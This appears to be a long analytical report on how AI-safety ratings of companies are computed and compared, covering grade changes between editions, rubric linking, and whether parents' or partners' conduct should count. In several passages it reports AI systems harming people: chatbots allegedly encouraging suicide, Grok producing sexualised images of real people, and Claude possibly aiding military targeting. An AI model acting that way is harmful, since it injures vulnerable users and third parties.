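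Most of xAI's loss came from governance, where it fell from D to F, and from information sharing, where it fell from C to D. A likely cause is that xAI answered FLI's survey in December but not in July. Nearly half of the survey concerns whistleblowing, which is the subject of three of the four governance indicators. One information-sharing indicator records whether a company answered the survey.

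The other companies' grades make this explanation less convincing. The last column below compares the average grade across the five domains whose indicators did not change. The averages are approximate because they are calculated from the printed letter grades, which are rounded.

| Company | Answered the survey in December and July | Change in overall score | Change in the five unchanged domains |
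|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No, then yes | +0.22 | +0.32 |
| Anthropic | Both times | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| OpenAI | Both times | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Google DeepMind | Both times | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Neither time | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| Z.ai | Both times | −0.24 | −0.60 |
| xAI | Yes, then no | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | Neither time | −0.55 | −0.60 |

Something other than the survey must have lowered Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades. Z.ai answered the survey both times and DeepSeek neither time, yet both lost slightly more than xAI in the unchanged domains, and both fell from D to F on governance. Meta's score rose when it started answering and xAI's fell when it stopped, as one would expect if the survey mattered, but whatever lowered the other two companies' grades may have lowered xAI's too.

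The reviewers may have become stricter. In risk assessment, six of the eight companies received a lower grade in July, although the domain's six indicators had not changed. OpenAI fell from B to C+, even though FLI reports that it now leads the domain because of its broader testing. A stricter panel seems more likely to explain at least part of the change than worse practice at six companies at once. FLI had also added summaries of new American state laws to the grading sheets. It told reviewers not to treat the summaries as a rubric, but a company with no whistleblowing policy may look worse beside a law on the subject.

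xAI's ranking, which fell from fourth to seventh, is a little more informative, because a panel that marks everyone more harshly should not change the order. But xAI would have fallen only from fourth to fifth on the five unchanged domains. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai overtook it because their grades for current harms rose.

xAI did lose ground to Meta on nearly every comparison. Reviewers also gave specific reasons for concern, such as finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team. These criticisms are better evidence about xAI than the change from D to F, which could have happened even if xAI had changed very little.

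### How to link two editions

Suppose that Halyard, the invented developer, scores 60 in one edition and 45 in the next, after the rater has rewritten its rubric. A newspaper would report a 15-point fall. To find out how much of it is real, the rater can also score the new evidence on the old rubric. If the result is 55, the fall has two parts:

55 − 60 = −5, the change in Halyard as measured by the old questions

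45 − 55 = −10, the effect of the new rubric

The rater can then report that Halyard lost five points and that the new test is ten points harder for it. This is the most useful remedy because it measures the effect of the new questions directly.

Before converting old scores to the new scale so that a graph can show one continuous line, the rater should score several companies on both rubrics, because the new one may be harder for some companies than for others. The method of conversion can also affect the result. Subtracting ten points from Halyard's old score gives 50, and multiplying it by 45/55 gives 49, so the choice hardly matters for Halyard. It matters more for a rival that scored 20 in the first edition, whose converted score would be 10 by subtraction and about 16 by multiplication.

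Scoring everything twice is expensive. For the 2025 FMTI, the team would have had to score nine matched companies on the 91 old indicators that it had changed or dropped:

91 × 9 = 819

That is almost two-thirds as many judgements as the 1,300 in the whole edition, and the companies' reports covered only the new questions. A random sample of 30 old indicators would need 270 judgements and would still show the difference fairly well. Better still, a rater can keep 20 or 30 indicators unchanged from one edition to the next. Exam boards similarly reuse some questions each year, which helps them tell a harder paper from a weaker group of students. The FMTI kept nine indicators, which is too few for this.

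A rater can also score the old evidence on the new rubric. If Halyard's documents from the first edition would have earned 52 on the new rubric, its score fell by seven points on that rubric and by five on the old one. Both figures are correct, because the rubrics weight subjects differently. The method works well for safety frameworks, since the old texts still exist, but badly for anything that depends on a survey, because nobody asked the new questions at the time. Scoring every missing answer as zero would make the company's past look worse than it was and exaggerate its progress.

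Recalculating old scores can also mislead people who don't know it was done. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (2021), by Florian Berg, Kornelia Fabisik and Zacharias Sautner, found that Refinitiv, which rates companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, had repeatedly rewritten its past ratings. Companies with higher ratings had performed better on the stock market in the rewritten data, but the paper found no such link in the original data. An investor who tested a strategy on the rewritten ratings could therefore have found a profit that nobody using the original ones would have made. A rater that recalculates old scores should keep the originals online and label both versions.

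The Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries on health, education and income, is a more encouraging precedent. It suggests that an index can remain trusted after revisions if its publisher is open about them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the index changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism, yet remains one of the most trusted and popular measures of its kind. The UN also recalculates past figures by its current method and advises readers to use the recalculated figures rather than compare old reports.

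When a rater lacks the resources for any of this, it can declare a series break, telling readers that scores before and after a certain date do not measure the same thing. On a graph, it would leave a gap between the two editions instead of joining them with a line. This takes no extra work, and the FMTI should have done it in 2025. It could then have reported in its headline that companies averaged 41 on a harder test, and used the withdrawn disclosures as the evidence of decline. A break in 2024 would also have been sensible, because the FMTI switched from searching for information to asking companies for it.

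FLI's reviewers give one grade for a whole domain instead of scoring each indicator, so nobody can recalculate the July grades without the two new indicators. FLI could ask reviewers for two grades in any domain it has revised, one with the new indicators and one without.

To find out whether the panel has become stricter, FLI could mix a few of the previous edition's grading sheets in with the current ones, with the dates and old grades removed. Some reviewers would recognise the evidence, but the check would still be useful. If the July panel had given DeepSeek's December evidence an F for governance instead of a D, FLI would have known that the panel's standard had changed rather than the company. Until it runs a check like this, FLI should leave out the arrow when a score has changed by only 0.03.

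## When a subsidiary's or partner's conduct counts against a company

Companies can also change owners between editions of an assessment. The rocket manufacturer SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026, between two consecutive FLI grades for xAI. Anyone comparing those grades has to ask whether they describe the same company, and whether SpaceX's conduct should now count against xAI.

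Raters draw a company's boundary in different places even when its ownership stays the same. In assessing the Gemini and Qwen models, FLI grades Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, while Wan and colleagues grade Google and Alibaba. Much of FLI's evidence comes from elsewhere in each corporate group, although the names it uses suggest that it grades only the subsidiary.

### Evidence from outside the lab

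FLI's methodology has no rule for when another company's conduct counts, but its staff gave reviewers a good deal of evidence about parent companies, investments and partners.

| Company graded | Evidence from elsewhere | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Lawsuits over chatbots made by Character.AI, a separate company | Current harms |
| Google DeepMind | Google's contracts with the Pentagon and the Israeli government | Current harms |
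| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, and complaints by its sales and cloud staff | Governance |
| Google DeepMind | Lobbying by trade associations to which Google belongs | Information sharing |
| Alibaba Cloud | A satellite-navigation venture with Norinco, a state-owned arms maker | Current harms |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba Group's code of ethics, and its dismissal in 2021 of an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault | Governance |
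| Meta | A Pentagon contract won by Scale AI, in which Meta has invested | Current harms |

Evidence about a parent can also help a company. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, so FLI relied on Google's code of conduct and survey answers. FLI scored this material 5.6 out of 10 for quality, close to Anthropic's 5.7. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.5 based on its parent group's code of ethics, while DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. A rater who accepts a parent's policies as evidence should also consider how the parent treats people who report concerns under them.

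### xAI and SpaceX

The ownership of xAI has changed repeatedly since early 2025:

- In March 2025, xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, for $33 billion in shares, according to Fortune (2026).
- In January 2026, Tesla revealed that it had invested $2 billion in xAI.
- On 2 February, SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, as Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reports. State filings described by Newser (2026) list SpaceX as the managing member of xAI's holding company.
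- On 6 May, Elon Musk announced that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026).
- On 6 July, the company adopted the new name, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports.

FLI's evidence cutoff fell between Musk's announcement and the change of name. FLI noted the purchase in its evidence on company structure but otherwise treated xAI much as before. In May, for example, the Pentagon reached agreements with several companies to use their AI on classified networks. FLI lists these agreements for OpenAI and Google but includes none in xAI's entry on military use, although the Guardian report it cites also names SpaceX. Readers can't tell whether FLI missed SpaceX's agreement or thought it did not concern xAI. The omission probably made little difference,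 because xAI received an F for current harms anyway.

SpaceX's decisions about AI clearly matter to the grade. Its offering documents describe xAI as the foundation of its AI division, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026). The people who run SpaceX can presumably decide how much that division spends on safety and which military contracts it accepts. But counting everything SpaceX does would make the grade less useful, since a failed rocket launch, for example, doesn't show how carefully anyone tested Grok.

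The case for counting X is stronger. People made and shared many of Grok's sexualised images on X. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) notes that one holding company owned both the AI business and the social network. In January, X announced it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Journalists then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. A rater who looked at only one product might have concluded that the company had fixed the problem.

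Dissolving xAI would also make it harder to decide what to grade. While xAI was a subsidiary, a rater could grade it as a separate legal entity. If it is now a division, a rater who grades only legal entities has to grade all of SpaceX, including its rocket business. It would make more sense to keep grading the people and systems that produce Grok, and to print "SpaceXAI, formerly xAI" beside the grade.

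### Google DeepMind inside Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms barred military and surveillance uses of DeepMind's technology. Google later made a similar public promise about its own AI, then dropped it in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post explaining the decision. In April 2026, around 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, signed a letter urging Google not to deepen its work with the Pentagon. Within days, reports confirmed that the Pentagon would use Gemini on classified networks.

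Google had the power to sign the agreement, and its decision determines how the military can use DeepMind's main model. Google's conduct therefore belongs in the grade, whichever company the grade names. A rater that looked only at DeepMind might give the lab credit for its staff's objections.

The same is true of lobbying. FLI's reviewers criticised the gap between Hassabis's public warnings about AI and Google's behaviour in politics. Someone who reads only Hassabis's interviews would get a misleading idea of which laws the company wants.

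Other evidence about Google has little to do with AI. FLI lists three recent disputes over alleged retaliation. In the first, a DeepMind engineer claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google denies. In the second, a saleswoman in Britain alleged retaliation after she reported a manager for telling clients about his swinger lifestyle and showing them a nude photo of his wife. A judge dismissed all her claims. In the third, a former director in Google's cloud business says that his supervisor marginalised him after he reported her for, among other things, being drunk at work. These cases have some relevance because DeepMind's staff may use the same complaints system, but they are weak evidence of what would happen to a researcher who reported a dangerous model.

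Character.AI is harder to classify because Google never owned it. Two former Google employees founded the company, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued both companies in 2024, alleging that one of these chatbots had encouraged her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Her lawyers called Google a "co-creator" because it had contributed money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI was separate and had designed and managed its own models. The parties settled that case and four others in 2026, so no court decided which description was right.

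Google rehired the founders in August 2024, six months after the boy's death. That does not make Google responsible for what they did elsewhere, though earlier help with money or technology might. FLI's reviewers still cited the Character.AI lawsuits when they graded Google DeepMind for current harms. A separate case about Gemini is much better evidence because, whatever a court decides, Google made that model and ran the service. In that case, Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini drove his 36-year-old son to suicide, while Google says that the chatbot referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

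### Claude and the school in Minab

Anthropic and the software company Palantir have been partners since November 2024, when they agreed with Amazon's cloud division to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. Neither owns a stake in the other that would make them one group. The American military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and identify possible targets, and Maven reportedly included Claude when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026.

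That day, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab at least twice. FLI reports that 175 to 180 people died, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. Elsewhere in its report, it says that around 120 children were killed.

The Washington Post's reporting suggested that Claude may have been involved in targeting the school. Nobody has publicly established whether it was involved or, if so, how. Claude might have suggested the target, summarised information about it or had no part in the decision. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied Claude's involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that the use did not breach Anthropic's limits, because a human made the final decision.

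The cause of the strike is also in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If an old database wrongly listed the school as a military site, Claude may have repeated the error, but any other software using the same database might have done so too.

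FLI describes this uncertainty inconsistently. In its grading sheets, it calls Claude's involvement "alleged" and warns that some claims about military use rest on contested reporting. In the conclusion, it refers to military AI "reportedly contributing to mass civilian casualties", a stronger claim than that Claude *may* have been involved. The strike also appears under two of the nine indicators for current harms, one on safety incidents and one on military use, so a reviewer could easily have counted it twice.

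The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" but still gave it the best grade for current harms, a B-. Nobody outside FLI can tell how much the strike cost Anthropic. Even a small deduction could have mattered. Raising that grade by one step, to a B, would add about 0.05 to the overall score:

0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05

Anthropic would then have scored 2.71 instead of 2.66, just enough to raise its overall grade from a C+ to a B-. If the reviewers had instead failed it on the whole domain, it would have scored about 2.2, slightly behind OpenAI's 2.28. So the decision about what to attribute to Anthropic could affect both its grade and its first-place ranking.

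Anthropic was also the only company whose military work the reviewers explicitly weighed, although OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral all seek defence business. Mistral gets 10–15% of its revenue from defence, and its chief executive has said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business." Two days before the strike, Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. A fair rater would apply the same questions to every company that sells to armed forces, even if a reported link to an atrocity draws attention to one of them.

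### Four rules for attribution

A rater could use any of four rules:

- Legal ownership: count the conduct of companies that own the developer, belong to it or share its controlling owner.
- Operational control: count the decisions of whoever can direct the work in question, for example by ordering more tests or delaying a release.
- Contractual influence: count a partner's or customer's conduct if the developer could restrict, monitor or end it under a contract.
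- Foreseeable use: count harm that a careful developer should have expected when it supplied the model, even if it could not control the user.

They give quite different results in the three cases.

| Rule | xAI and SpaceX | Google DeepMind and Google | Anthropic and Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | SpaceX's and X's conduct counts; Tesla's does not if its small stake is the only link | All of Google's conduct counts; Character.AI's does not | Palantir's and the Pentagon's conduct does not count |
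| Operational control | SpaceX's decisions about Grok count; its rocket launches do not | Google's decisions about Gemini and AI laws count; a dispute in its sales team does not | Anthropic's decision to supply Claude counts; the choice of target does not |
| Contractual influence | Customers' use of Grok counts where xAI could restrict it | Military use of Gemini counts where Google could restrict it; Character.AI's conduct counts only if Google had a say in it | The strike counts if Claude contributed and Anthropic could have restricted or monitored that use |
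| Foreseeable use | Sexualised images made by users count | Harm to vulnerable Gemini users counts; Character.AI's conduct counts if Google knowingly supplied technology for it | The strike counts if Claude contributed |

Legal ownership is the easiest rule to apply, because a rater can look up who owns a company, but it is also the crudest. A rater using it would hold xAI responsible for rocket launches but ignore everything that Anthropic's military customers do with Claude.

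Operational control suits the main question better because most safety grades concern decisions about building, testing and releasing AI. It is harder to check because companies rarely publish who can overrule whom. FLI's reviewers complained that they could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. When outsiders can't tell who has operational control, a rater could reasonably assume that a parent with a controlling stake has it until the company shows otherwise.

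Contracts and foreseeable uses matter most for partners. Assessing either requires information that outsiders often lack, such as the terms of a classified contract or what a developer knew when it signed.

### Practice in other fields

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a company's affiliates broadly but uses the definition for the limited purpose of helping to decide which developers are "large". Affiliates include any business that controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through other companies. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SpaceX's revenue now counts towards xAI's total, and Bloomberg describes the revenue of xAI's holding company as scant by comparison.

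The safety duties still fall on the developer, and the affiliate clause does not make xAI answerable for everything SpaceX does. A rater could likewise use ownership to decide which companies to cover and a narrower rule to decide which conduct counts against them.

Credit-rating agencies have to judge how much a subsidiary depends on its parent. S&P Global Ratings first assesses many subsidiaries on their own, then adjusts for the group. It sorts subsidiaries into five classes, from "core" to "nonstrategic", based partly on how important they are to the group's strategy and how likely the group is to sell them. A core subsidiary usually gets the group's rating, while a nonstrategic one is rated mainly on its own finances. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI would probably both count as core.

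AI raters should be careful about copying the adjustment that credit analysts make for a parent company. That adjustment mainly reflects whether the parent would pay its subsidiary's debts or drain its cash. A parent can easily move money to or from a subsidiary, but SpaceX's experience of making rockets safe does not make Grok any safer. The more useful practice to copy is assessing the lab first and then showing how much the parent's conduct changes the result.

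Ranking Digital Rights, which rates technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression, offers a closer model. For a telecoms company, it separately assesses the parent group, a local operating company and particular services, such as prepaid mobile. Suppose Halyard, the invented AI developer, belongs to a conglomerate. The parent scores 30 for its conduct on AI, Halyard scores 70 for its own policies and its chatbot scores 50. The average is 50, the same as if all three had scored 50. Publishing the three scores would show that the parent is the main problem.

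The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for reporting greenhouse gas emissions, has long given companies a similar choice. Under the equity-share approach, a company reports emissions in proportion to how much of each operation it owns. Under the control approach, it reports all emissions from operations it controls and none from those it has invested in but doesn't control.

Meta's investment in Scale AI shows how much the choice can matter. Meta bought a 49% stake without voting rights in 2025, and FLI includes a $500 million Pentagon contract that Scale won in May 2026 in its evidence on Meta. An equity-share rule would attribute $245 million of the contract to Meta:

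0.49 × 500 = 245

A control rule would attribute none of Scale's conduct to Meta, unless Meta has influence over Scale by some other route. At the value SpaceX put on xAI, Tesla's $2 billion investment was worth about 0.8% of the company. Dividing responsibility by ownership share works for emissions, because tonnes of carbon dioxide can be added up, but it works badly for safety, because a grade such as an F can't sensibly be split between owners.

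A rater also shouldn't let each company choose its own approach, because companies would pick the one that gave them the better grade. But the Protocol's separate reporting categories are worth copying. Companies report emissions from their own operations separately from those of their suppliers and customers, including emissions from the use of the products they sell. Several companies may report the same tonne in the second category. A rater could similarly list the Minab strike as a possible harm involving both Anthropic and Palantir, without deciding each company's share of the blame or counting the strike in their grades for testing.

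### Moving conduct to another company

If a rater counts only what the developer itself does, a company can raise its grade by moving poorly rated business to an affiliate. Suppose Halyard sells its model to armed forces and loses points for weak safeguards on military use. If it sets up a sister company, Halyard Federal, and transfers the contracts, its grade goes up even though the same customers still use the same model with the same safeguards.

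Companies can also leave unpopular work to others without setting up anything new. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed Illinois's AI safety bill, so neither company had to speak against the bill. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped to found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against AI rules it considers burdensome. OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups, and it endorsed the Illinois bill, but FLI's reviewers still criticised its connection to Leading the Future.

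These links vary in strength. A trade association speaks for many members, and one of them may disagree with a particular position. A founder may also spend private money on causes the company doesn't support. A rater could ask each company whether it supports the position and publish the answer. If Google said that it favoured the Illinois bill, it would deserve credit for saying so, but also questions about why it belongs to an association that disagrees. If Google refused to answer, the association's position would be reasonable evidence of Google's own.

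### Blame for what a developer cannot see

A rater can also make the opposite mistake and hold a developer responsible for events it could neither observe nor prevent. Open-weight models are the clearest example. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI. Because DeepSeek's models are open, Norinco could have used them without DeepSeek's approval or knowledge. An American official alleges that DeepSeek has helped China's armed forces more directly, which would be much stronger grounds for criticism.

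Counting every foreseeable misuse would also penalize companies for having popular models. A model with a hundred million users will probably be involved in more crimes than one with a hundred thousand, even if its developer takes more care.

Anthropic's position is somewhere in between. It didn't run Maven or choose the targets, and because the work was classified, it may have been limited in what it could see. But it chose the customer and negotiated the terms. For national security agencies, it had also built versions of Claude that "refuse less" when working with classified material, though the public doesn't know whether Maven used one of them. Its two limits ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Neither would stop an officer from using Claude to help select a target, as long as a human approved the strike.

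A rater can judge those decisions without waiting for the Pentagon's investigation. Anthropic deserves some credit for insisting on limits even though it lost a government contract over them, but also criticism for supplying a model for such high-stakes work if it had no reliable way to learn about serious errors. That criticism would still apply if investigators found that Claude was not involved in the Minab strike. If they found that Claude recommended the school as a target, the case for a lower grade would be much stronger.

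Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon complicates the question of control. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ability is a reason to hold Anthropic responsible for how Claude generally behaves, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have seen or stopped a particular strike.

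### Naming whoever has the information

In the FMTI, Wan and colleagues partly address the problem of missing information by giving credit to any developer that says who holds the information it lacks, such as the supplier that knows a model's energy use. If a contract forbids the developer to disclose something, they generally still award the point, as long as the developer is clear about the restriction.

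This rule makes sense for measuring openness because it gives companies a reason to admit what they don't know and helps outsiders learn whom to ask. But knowing that only the Pentagon has records of how it used a model does not make the model safer. If a safety rater gave full marks for the same answer, developers could sign contracts that kept them ignorant without lowering their scores.

A safety rater could score openness and oversight separately. The developer would get a point for openness if it named whoever had the information, but a point for oversight only if it had secured a right to be told about serious incidents. It could earn part of the oversight point by showing that it had asked for such a right and been refused. The rater would then send its questions to the named party and publish any reply.

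Anthropic could disclose what its agreements for Maven allowed it to monitor and whether it had asked Palantir or the Pentagon about Minab. The FMTI already has an indicator for a developer's five largest government contracts, so asking about their terms would be a small extension. Some answers may be classified, but Anthropic could probably say whether it had asked about Minab without revealing how the military chooses its targets.
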